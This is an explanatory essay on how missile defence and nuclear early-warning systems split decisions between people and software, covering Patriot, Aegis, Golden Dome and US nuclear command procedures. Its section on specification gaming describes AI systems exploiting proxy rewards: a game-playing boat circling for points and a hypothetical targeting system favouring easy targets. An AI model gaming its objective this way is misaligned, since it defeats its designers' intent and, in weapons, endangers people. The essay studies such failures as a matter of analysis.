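# Specification gaming and automated decisions in missile defence and nuclear early warning

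## What it means to hand a military decision to software

Missile defence means finding an incoming missile and destroying it before it arrives. Nuclear early warning uses satellites, radars and command centres to detect a missile launch and judge whether it is an attack. Both leave people minutes or seconds to respond, so both have relied on computers for decades. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at MIT invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The survey found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences.

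Militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems. A prominent American example is Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with sensors and interceptors in orbit. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the shield's first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons.

Software that takes over a military decision might meet the objective its designers wrote down but defeat the purpose they intended, which researchers call specification gaming. A fault might also make a system act without anyone's permission. Where either could happen depends on which decisions software already makes.

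### From sensor to weapon

The path from sensor to weapon, which military writers often call the kill chain, has five steps: detect, track, classify, authorise and engage.

A radar detects objects by sending out radio signals and registering those that bounce back. Software does nearly all of this work, but people choose where to aim the sensors and can question a doubtful signal.

To track an object, a program joins successive detections into a path and projects the path forward. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets at once, far more than a crew could plot by hand. Tracking gets harder when objects fly close together, and the Pentagon is looking to AI for help. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry for software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports, and shows the result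 within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The software should also issue alerts with confidence scores, which could go to an analyst who must act on them, to a person who supervises, or straight to another machine.

Classification determines what the object is and whether it is a threat. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a warship's last defence, uses a simple test. Its program checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range the crew can adjust. Larger systems often add a radio query known as identification, friend or foe, in which a correct reply identifies a friend. An aircraft that doesn't reply is not necessarily an enemy, so crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some programs also rank threats. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will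 land and may suggest letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value.

Authorisation is permission to fire. A person may approve each shot, or may approve a whole class of shots in advance by switching on a mode in which the program fires at whatever meets its conditions.

Engagement is the act of firing a weapon at a particular target. Software usually aims the weapon and times the shot, though a person may still be able to abort. SIPRI reports that Britain's Rapier system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, which leaves little time for deliberation.

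Nuclear early warning begins with the same steps as missile defence. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the finding to human operators, who validate it. Leaders then receive a warning, which does not directly cause any weapon to fire.

The steps are not fully separate, because whoever authorises a shot sees only what the earlier steps passed on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make this point in *AI Decision Support Systems* about software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets or courses of action to a commander. The commander formally decides, but the program has already selected and ordered the options, and a count of who authorises each shot will miss that influence.

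### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how a person stands in relation to a system's action.

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, for example, has a setting that requires the operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. SIPRI assumes that guns like the Phalanx normally run this way, because they fire at missiles that are seconds from impact.

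With a *human out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters unaided since the early 1990s, is arguably such a system, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

These are often settings rather than fixed properties of a machine. The Super aEgis II can run in all three. Its maker, DODAAM, first designed it to work fully autonomously, then added the stricter modes after prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes. DODAAM says every current user has chosen to keep a human in the loop. Just Security describes a similar choice with the Altius, an American drone. It can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but operators have reportedly had a person approve each attack. An outsider who knows what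 a weapon can do therefore may not know how a unit uses it. The Patriot missile system also has more than one mode.

The phrases also imply more human oversight than they require. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that in American usage, "human in the loop" covers "fire and forget" missiles, for which a person picks the target and the missile does the rest without supervision. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in War on the Rocks in 2025 that loop language falsely implies continuous human oversight and that it may be time to drop it. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found no shared definition of the loop terms, or of "human control", among the states that use them.

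Horowitz's complaint is fair, but the terms are still useful when a speaker ties them to one action. "The launcher cannot fire until an officer approves this target" is much more informative than "A human is in the loop", and someone can check whether it is true.

### How control passes to software

People can hand control to software by explicit order, which may come long before the event it governs. SIPRI reports that in air defence, a commander decides whether to activate the system and can stop it afterwards. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system must then refuse.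 They want people to write those rules in advance and rehearse them. Their model is Israel's civil-defence alerts, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning with no person in the chain because officials set the conditions beforehand.

Control can also pass to software by default. A system with a human on the loop goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so an operator who is busy, unsure or slow has in effect consented. Sometimes there is no time for a veto. Some armoured vehicles carry devices that shoot down incoming rockets, and one German model reacts in less than a thousandth of a second. The crew can switch such a device off but cannot review individual shots. A milder form of default occurs when a person must approve a recommendation but has no time to verify it, so the approval is a formality and the software's choice stands.

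The remaining route is error, where the system acts although nobody ordered it to and its rules did not treat silence as permission. Designers guard against this by making systems fail-safe, so that a fault leaves them in a harmless state. Published details of Israel's Trophy, another vehicle-protection device, suggest that it shuts down if it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. A related American policy requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended.

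### Specification gaming, bugs and mistakes

A system can also stay within its authority, work exactly as built, and still do the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

A well-known example comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a program to finish the race as quickly as possible. A reward that arrives only at the finish line gives a program little to learn from, so they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course. The program learned to collect as many points as it could by steering the boat in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over, and it did not complete the course. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,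 adds that the boat repeatedly set itself on fire along the way. The points were a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what people want.

Nothing in that program was broken. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the description of the task, not to the learning algorithm. They also conclude that a better algorithm makes the problem worse, because it can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

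Unlike specification gaming, an ordinary bug is a failure of the code to carry out its specification. If a programming slip made the Phalanx treat objects flying away from the ship as approaching, engineers could find and correct the faulty line, and the gun would then behave as they had planned. The boat's code has no faulty line to fix, so its designers would have to change what they reward.

Specification gaming is also different from operator error. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner, after the ship's crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system had reportedly detected the aircraft accurately and notified the crew that it was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. SIPRI acknowledges, however, that a confusing display can contribute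 to such errors.

Software bugs and specification gaming overlap when a learning system exploits a bug. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. This was specification gaming because the learning process found the bug and kept using it when doing so was rewarded.

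Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine military software that learns to favour low-value targets over the high-value ones its users care about, because the low-value targets are easy to confirm. The example is hypothetical, but they note that researchers have observed this type of failure in experiments with advanced AI models.

### Fixed rules and systems that learn

How much this danger applies to missile defence depends on how engineers built the software. In fixed-rule software, programmers write out the conditions and the response to each. The Phalanx's speed test is one such rule. Target-recognition software that compares a sensor reading with a stored library of signatures and reports a match or no match also follows fixed rules. SIPRI found in 2017 that air defence systems still worked on the same principle as the Mark 56, and that machine learning for weapons was still confined to the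 laboratory.

That finding is nine years old, and the boundary has moved. The North American Aerospace Defense Command uses a tool called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, and Mishra and Reiner list it among machine-learning systems that support early warning. Arms makers such as Northrop Grumman and BAE have joined with AI companies to bring AI into missile defence. But Mishra and Reiner also say that missile early warning relies on rule-based software, and that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify. The public evidence suggests that learning systems are being added around a core of fixed rules, mostly to detect, track and classify.

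A learning system gets its behaviour from training. In supervised learning, engineers show it examples labelled with the right answers, such as radar returns marked "missile" or "aircraft", and it adjusts itself until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a reward for good results. The reward is its only information about what the engineers want, and the boat went wrong because its reward did not match the outcome they wanted. The finished system may also be a "black box", meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but struggle to explain how it gets from one to the other, or to predict how it will respond to data unlike its training examples. American policy therefore requires fresh testing when machine learning changes how a weapon system operates.

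Specification gaming in the strict sense requires an optimiser, a process that compares many possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score best. A fixed rule does not search in this way. If the Phalanx's speed range is badly chosen, the gun will fire at the wrong things or ignore the right ones, but the flaw is in a rule that an engineer can read, and the gun will not develop new ways to exploit it.

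A program can optimise without having learned from data, however. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe how Golden Dome, in a large attack, would have to decide which interceptor should take which missile and which missiles to leave for later layers of defence, with no time for a human decision on each shot. A program could do this by calculating which allocation scores highest. If the score left out something that mattered, the highest-scoring allocation might not be the best defence.

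### What secrecy leaves open

Much of the information that would settle these matters is classified. SIPRI could not compare the rules under which different countries operate their air defences, because too little information was public. The criteria that vehicle-protection systems use to rank incoming threats are secret, and the data for developing target-recognition software often are too. Of 154 systems with some autonomous targeting, SIPRI could identify 50 as aids to a human decision and 49 as able to attack without direct human involvement. Another 31 were known to serve as decision aids, but SIPRI could not tell whether they could also attack on their own.

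It is even harder for outsiders to learn how nuclear systems work. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and equipment that warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. Su and colleagues call its structure opaque and say it varies widely between countries. Just Security found no report that the Pentagon has deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapon systems, and no direct statement that it has not.

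The Pentagon forbade officials to talk about the Golden Dome programme in 2025 (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the programme's contract awards for the rule that would connect sensor to shooter, or a test that would prove it, and found neither. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is secret or has not been written yet.

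## How missile-defence systems divide decisions between crew and computer

The public does not yet know what rule will connect Golden Dome's sensors to its weapons, but older American systems have used such rules for decades, and people who know those systems well have described how they work. The Army's Patriot defends troops, bases and cities, and the Navy's Aegis defends ships. Both can fire with or without a person's approval. They differ mostly in who writes the computer's rules and how finely a crew can adjust them.

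### Patriot's two modes

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 to defend against aircraft, and from 1988 it upgraded the system to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains which tasks the computer does and which the crew does.

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, perhaps as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes in on radars. The crew see only a track that already carries the computer's label. They add information the radar cannot provide, such as whose object it might be, and can query the computer to check the label. They then judge whether the track is hostile and whether they may shoot at it under their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may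 fire.

The two modes are alike up to this point. In semi-automatic mode, the system then fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

If a crew is distracted or unsure and does nothing, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode lets the target through, while one in automatic mode shoots at it. Holding fire is probably the worse error when a ballistic missile is falling on a city, but firing is probably worse when the target is an unidentified aircraft that might be friendly.

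An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, because it was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate a great deal of risk. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered air, where the computer is much more likely to misidentify an object.

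Hawley's main complaint is that in automatic mode, crews have few ways to influence the computer's choice of targets, short of stopping a shot. He also calls the rules brittle, meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's original guidance was not to use the mode at all. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and engaging them was too fast and complicated for people to direct. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on it.

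Whether a Patriot can fire depends on the status of its launchers and on rules about permission, as well as on the mode switch. After a battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". They apparently wanted a second look at each target. But with the system still in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, and a Patriot destroyed an American fighter after one such order. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote.

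### Aegis and the rules its crews write

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crews can specify much more precisely than Patriot crews what the computer may do alone. As the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018), officers write rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each one describes a type of track by features such as speed, altitude and direction, and sets how much the computer may do in response.

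Scharre lists four levels. In Manual, a person directs each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM (named for the Navy's Standard Missile) automates more of the preparation but, despite its name, still requires a person to act before the ship fires. Auto-Special is the only level in which the ship fires at whatever matches the rule unless somebody intervenes.

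A ship's officers prepare these rules in advance, some for when they can examine each possible threat and others for attacks too large for that. A captain could, for example, let the computer fire without human approval at fast, low objects coming from a hostile coast, but require a person to decide on every other track. Patriot crews have much less room to make such distinctions in automatic mode.

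Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, characterise the Army's practice with Patriot as a bias towards the system and the Navy's practice with Aegis as a bias towards the human. They attribute such differences to doctrine, training and certification as well as to technology. They treat Aegis as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Flight 655 even though the ship's computer was reportedly tracking it accurately.

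### What deciding in advance changes

An officer who approves a single shot decides whether one particular object is an enemy. Writing a doctrine statement also requires human judgement, but the officer decides in advance what sort of object the ship should fire at whenever the rule is active, without knowing the case to which the computer will apply it.

A hypothetical rule might have a ship's computer fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed, below a certain height, and without a friendly reply to the radio query. Officers can spend a week consulting lawyers, testing the rule against recordings of past flights and arguing about awkward cases. Someone may point out that a damaged friendly jet, flying home fast and low with a broken radio, would match the rule, and the officers can then set aside a corridor for returning aircraft. If nobody thinks of this case, the computer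 will fire at such a jet unless someone notices in time.

An officer on watch who had heard that a pilot was in trouble might have saved that jet. But the same officer, frightened and with seconds to decide, might also shoot down a friendly aircraft that the system would not have fired on under a careful rule. People who write the rule in advance have time to think and colleagues to consult, but they know less about the event.

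A bad rule also causes the same mistake every time a track matches it, on every ship that has loaded it, whereas a hasty officer misjudges one track. But people can inspect a written rule before a battle and correct it after an accident, which they can't do with a snap judgement.

During operation, someone still has to decide when to activate the rule and watch what it does. The rule also relies on the computer classifying objects correctly. Hawley describes a case in which Patriot classified radar interference as a ballistic missile. Even a perfect rule for ballistic missiles would have failed there, because the classification was already wrong before the rule applied.

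The Army now wants to put more of its operators' work into software. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), it hopes AI will reduce the manpower needed to run Golden Dome, and it plans to adapt technology from the missile defences it is helping to build on Guam. Major General Frank Lozano, who oversaw the Army's missile programmes, described defining the operators' functions and then writing and coding a "decision rubric". Such a rubric is written in advance and can only include what someone can put into words, but experienced operators may notice that a track looks odd without being able to say why.

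### Golden Dome's sliding scale

Golden Dome would place another layer of software above systems such as Patriot and Aegis. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Guetlein (2026) called it a "system of systems" whose components can operate independently, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. He did not mention who would approve a shot. Guetlein called the command-and-control software a "glue layer" on top of the existing control systems (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*). Nine companies have been building it, according to AFCEA, a military communications association, and Guetlein wanted it ready in summer 2026.

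The Pentagon plans to build the shield in two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 it intends to combine existing weapons into a defence against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise strike on the country's leaders. By 2035 it intends to add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the shield's control software could spread to American forces overseas.

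Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports Guetlein's remarks at a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 August 2026. He said the software should gather data from every available sensor, make sense of it quickly, choose the best weapon for each threat, carry out the defence and then assess the damage. He said that all this requires AI, and that he wants to let "the warfighter" select how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", because a fight will move too fast for people to keep up.

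He returned to the idea on 14 September at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that he promised "100% human-in-the-loop" control only for peacetime. In the approach he described in both speeches, people choose the level of automation and can change it as a battle develops.

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that Golden Dome's command and control must be fully autonomous because an attack with many missiles, or with very fast ones, would leave people too little time to act (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, takes a middle position. He wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where he expects them to act faster (Defense One, 2025).

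Guetlein's scale is more flexible than either proposal, but it would sit above systems that already have their own modes. If the national command centre chose to approve every shot while a Patriot battery under it was in automatic mode, somebody would have to make sure that the battery followed the stricter setting. In 2003, an order involving Patriot launchers had a different effect from the one intended because the units that received it were in another mode. Guetlein says there should be "no seams" between the weapons, so the rules on who may fire them would have to fit together too.

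### Why interceptors in orbit force the issue

A Patriot crew can often take part in a decision about an aircraft. Interceptors in orbit would give people much less opportunity to do so, because one of their main purposes is to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, a period of a few minutes at most. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that each interceptor can strike only once and can reach the missile only if its orbit brings it within range at the right time. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) describes a plan for an AI-powered network that would pass tracking data in near-real time to these interceptors and to weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

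In a large attack, the crew has to decide quickly, and its choice for one missile also affects its choices for the others, because several interceptors might be able to reach each missile. Suppose interceptor A can reach missiles 1 and 2, while interceptor B can reach only missile 1. An officer who looks at missile 1 alone might approve a shot with A, which would leave nothing to stop missile 2. It would be better to use B against missile 1 and A against missile 2, but the officer can see that only by considering both missiles together. With ten missiles and three possible interceptors for each, there are up to 59,049 combinations to compare.

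Gopalaswamy and Dant expect that a large attack could involve hundreds of missiles, along with decoys and debris that resemble them. They compare the problem to that of a laser weapon, which must hold its beam on one target for seconds before turning to the next. The specification of one such laser, designed to destroy drones, lists what it can detect, track and defeat, but not which drone to attack first, so something else has to set that priority.

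In a large attack, an officer who approved whole plans rather than single shots would soon have too little time to examine any of them, because the plan would have to change whenever another missile appeared or an interceptor moved out of range. Most of the control people had would therefore come from deciding beforehand how the computer should make its plans.

A single missile is a less clear case. Choosing an interceptor would be simple, and an officer who was already watching and had authority to fire might have time to approve the shot. That would depend on how quickly the sensors confirmed the launch and how far the interceptor had to travel.

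No such interceptors are in service yet, so there is still time to write the rules. Twelve companies are competing to build them and have passed the first of four stages, which covered designs and component tests. Flight tests begin in 2027, the Arms Control Association reports. Guetlein told reporters in August that the Pentagon would decide whether to produce them only after companies had shown that the interceptors work within the wider shield and are affordable in large numbers.

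### Who moves the slider

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that Golden Dome needs variable automation, but object that Guetlein has described "a slider without deciding who moves it". His answer in August was "the warfighter", which could mean an operator at a console or the general in charge of Northern Command, the command responsible for defending the homeland. The two would have different information and authority. If the operator may raise the level of automation, a junior officer could hand over decisions that the general had meant to keep. If only the general may raise it, the system needs a way to continue when the general can't be reached.

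Guetlein said on 17 September that Golden Dome gives priority to stopping rogue-state and decapitation attacks. A surprise attack begins in what looks like peacetime, when his scale would require a person to approve every action. A decapitation attack targets senior decision-makers, possibly including those who could change the setting. The Pentagon could respond by allowing more automation in peacetime or by giving officers further down the chain authority in advance. Either choice would weaken the assurance that "100% human-in-the-loop" seems to offer.

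It is equally unclear what evidence should move the slider. Golden Dome's own software would produce the missile tracks whose growing number is the obvious evidence that an attack has quickened. If the software mistook debris for missiles, the error would make it look as if an attack were under way and give commanders a reason to let the software respond more freely. Commanders could guard against this by requiring confirmation from a separate source before raising the level, though that would take time. Gopalaswamy and Dant also ask what happens when an adversary has learned what moves the slider.

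A commander could judge the evidence better if the software showed how it had reached its conclusion. An article in The Space Review makes this argument about the Pentagon's Maven system, which tracks targets and recommends weapons to use against them. The article welcomes the system's speed but argues that the natural next step is to specify what such software should be able to show about its reasoning. For Golden Dome, that might mean showing which sensors detected a missile and whether any of their readings conflicted.

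Someone must also decide when to move the slider back. Guetlein's remarks concern a fight that is speeding up. A lull might mean that the attack has ended or that a second wave is coming, and a commander who expects another wave has good reason to leave the automation on. A time limit would help, since the system could return to human approval unless someone renewed the higher setting.

### Whether rules made in advance are human control

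Supporters of automation can reply that people control a machine by writing its rules, testing them and deciding when they apply. On this view, a computer that fires under a well-rehearsed rule is carrying out a human decision, even if nobody approves each shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend this approach for Golden Dome's weapons in space. They note that similar questions of authority have come up in nuclear command and control for 70 years, and that the answers have come from doctrine and law rather than software.

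They also show what can happen when people have not settled such questions beforehand, even if someone is there to decide. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent. Nobody there had authority to act, and the base had no rule setting out who could. The following month, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American post in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. People there had difficulty telling the two apart, and nobody fired an interceptor. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

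They offer Israel's automatic public alerts as a model for doing better. Israel's Home Front Command issues the alerts and has applied its rules to thousands of real launches. Few people would say that Israel has lost control of its alarms by automating them. Waiting for an officer to approve each alert would take up part of the short time civilians have to reach shelter.

The comparison supports the general principle better than it supports automated firing. A false alarm sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, which is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, but they can come out again. But nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on the wrong object. If the computer misidentified another country's satellite launch as a missile and an interceptor destroyed the rocket, that country might regard the shot as an attack. Officials can therefore set an alarm to go off on weaker evidence than they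 should require for firing an interceptor.

Israel has also learned from frequent attacks. After each launch, officials can check whether the alert went to the right places and correct the rule if it did not. Golden Dome's operators cannot expect to learn from thousands of real missiles, so they would depend on simulations and staged tests, which include only the situations somebody has thought of. These tests can show that the computer follows its rule, but they are much weaker evidence that the rule suits an attack nobody has seen before.

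Automated air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley, who has experience with Patriot, nobody has clearly defined the phrase. Officials would confidently say that a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. Rules written in advance could become a similar formality if contractors wrote them, officers signed them without studying them and exercises tested only the easy cases.

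The argument for advance rules is therefore strongest when the rules are written down and there is evidence of how they were tested. For Golden Dome, that would mean specifying who may raise the level of automation, what evidence that person must have, and which targets the system must not engage at any setting. Someone other than the builders should also check the test results. Albon (2026) reported in *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* that the Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee the programme's major test in June, though Guetlein said that a separate body leads such checks in close coordination with that office.

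## How nuclear early warning keeps people between an alarm and a launch

In the American system, a warning of nuclear attack goes to people, who judge whether to believe it, and only the president can order a nuclear strike. Golden Dome's commanders may one day be able to raise a setting until the system fires by itself, but American officials describe no such setting for nuclear weapons.

The network that carries warnings up and orders down has grown piecemeal since the 1950s. According to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), it has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, undersea cables and phone lines. The order of the steps is public, but the amount of evidence officers need at each step is not.

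### From a flash of heat to a conference call

A missile's engines give off intense heat, so satellites with infrared sensors are usually the first to detect a launch, within minutes of liftoff. The main American ones belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program as it prepares to field a new generation.

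*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls current systems semi-automated because software plots the track but people still interpret it. An operator who traces the signal to a faulty sensor or a known space launch can stop the alarm before it reaches anyone senior.

Ground radars supply the next evidence. Once a missile has climbed above the horizon, radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland, Britain and North Dakota can follow it. The North Dakota radar once belonged to Safeguard, the missile defence system from which Patriot inherited its automatic rules. A radar track helps officers work out where the object is going, and it may turn out to be a rocket heading for orbit or a test missile that will fall in the sea. If a radar that should detect the object finds nothing, officers have good reason to doubt the satellite's warning.

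That reasoning works only where radar covers the direction of attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) notes that the United States has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and could approach from the south. If a satellite alarm indicated an attack from that direction, an officer could not take the lack of a radar track as a sign that the alarm was false.

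Several commands share the work of assessment. North American Aerospace Defense Command warns of attacks on North America. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the software that fuses the data. US Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, how he would ensure that no part of the mission was neglected because two commands share it. He promised to work closely with Space Command and to have the system tested from end to end.

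If officers cannot dismiss the warning, they hold a series of conference calls. According to Hays, participants in the early calls assess the warning data. If they judge that an attack is imminent or under way, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details and consider responses. On a last call, participants oversee the sending of any order. Each call follows a script, partly so that nobody skips a check. The people on an early call can end the process, as they did in 1979 after a training tape fed a false attack into the warning system.

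The calls link the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders. A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president can choose one of the prepared options, ask for another, wait, or do nothing. Advisers can object, but they have no veto and cannot order a strike themselves. Correll told the senators that he supports this arrangement.

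### What the later checks can catch

If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once to the submarine, bomber or missile crews that will carry it out. The crews check that the message is genuine before they act.

Other safeguards limit what any one person can do. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to each confirm and carry out a critical step, so that one who is malicious, mistaken or unwell cannot do it alone. Hays adds that the military divides critical knowledge so that nobody knows enough to complete the procedure unaided. Coded locks on weapons guard against unauthorised use by someone who has possession of one.

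These checks can stop a forged order, a garbled one or a rogue officer, but not a genuine order that the president gave because of a false warning. A missile crew can verify who sent the message but has no independent way to find out whether enemy missiles are really in flight. The president is therefore the last person who could catch a false alarm, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

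The early steps therefore matter most for software that helps to interpret a warning. If the software misled the duty officers, the commanders and the president in the same way, the two-person rule and the coded locks would not stop the strike, even if they worked perfectly.

### Always and never

American nuclear forces must meet what officials call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never launch or explode without that order, whether by accident or because someone acted without authority. Hays uses the military's terms, "positive control" for "always" and "negative control" for "never".

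An enemy who thought the weapons might not work could be tempted to strike first, while a weapon that went off by mistake could kill many people and perhaps start a war.

Measures that serve one half can weaken the other. A coded lock makes unauthorised use harder, but it also prevents a crew without the code from obeying a valid order. The Navy's E-6B aircraft serve as spare command posts, and their crews can launch land-based missiles if an attack has destroyed the command posts on the ground. This helps to guarantee "always" but adds another place that the military must guard against misuse. Authentication eases the conflict because it lets people pass on an order without being able to create one, so an order can travel by many routes.

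The conflict also complicates fail-safe design. A fault that leaves a weapon inert satisfies "never" but violates "always". Warning sensors have a similar problem. A satellite that stops reporting may have broken down, or an enemy may have destroyed it at the start of an attack. Engineers cannot ensure that silence always means "no attack", so somebody has to find out why the satellite stopped reporting.

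The Pentagon tries to remove such doubts in advance by certifying nuclear warning equipment. Hays describes certification as a rigorous process meant to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. SBIRS has been certified, but newer networks of many smaller satellites, some of them commercial, may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified. Hays warns that the military is deploying these networks faster than it is deciding how to certify them or how much weight to give their data.

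### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The American warning system follows a principle called dual phenomenology, which means that two sensors relying on different physical effects should both indicate an attack before leaders have confidence in it. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects reflected radio waves. Sunlight glinting off high cloud might cause a false alarm from the satellite, but it would not produce a radar echo. Leaders can still be told about a warning before a second sensor confirms it. Hays thinks a report from the SBIRS infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

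An example with invented numbers shows how much a second sensor can add. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is one in ten million. Each sensor has a 99% chance of detecting an attack. In an hour without an attack, each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of raising a false alarm, or about one every 14 months.

Out of ten billion such hours, about 1,000 would contain an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms.

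| Sensors | Hours with a true alarm | Hours with a false alarm | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 980 | about 100 | about 91% |
| Two sensors that also share a fault | 980 | about 10,100 | about 9% |

A single alarm is almost certainly false, even though the sensor detects 99% of attacks, because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber true ones.

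Requiring two independent sensors to agree leads to far fewer false alarms, because both seldom give one in the same hour. The chance of that is one in ten thousand multiplied by one in ten thousand, or one in a hundred million. However, the risk of missing a real attack is slightly higher, since both sensors must detect it. Together they would miss about 20 of the 1,000 attacks, compared with about 10 for one sensor.

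The last row assumes that the sensors share a component, and that once in a million hours, or only about once in 114 years, a fault in it makes both raise the alarm together. Such faults are still a hundred times as common as two separate errors that coincide. They cause about 10,000 of the 10,100 false double alarms and lower the chance that a double alarm is real from about 91% to about 9%.

Real officers would have more information than two yes-or-no answers. They could see how many missiles the sensors reported and whether the tracks continued along a plausible path, and they could look again a minute later. The example also assumes a known chance of attack, which no one has in reality. If a severe political crisis had raised that chance to one in ten thousand per hour, the same alarm from one sensor would imply about a 50% chance of attack. Agahi similarly argues that software may be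 good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

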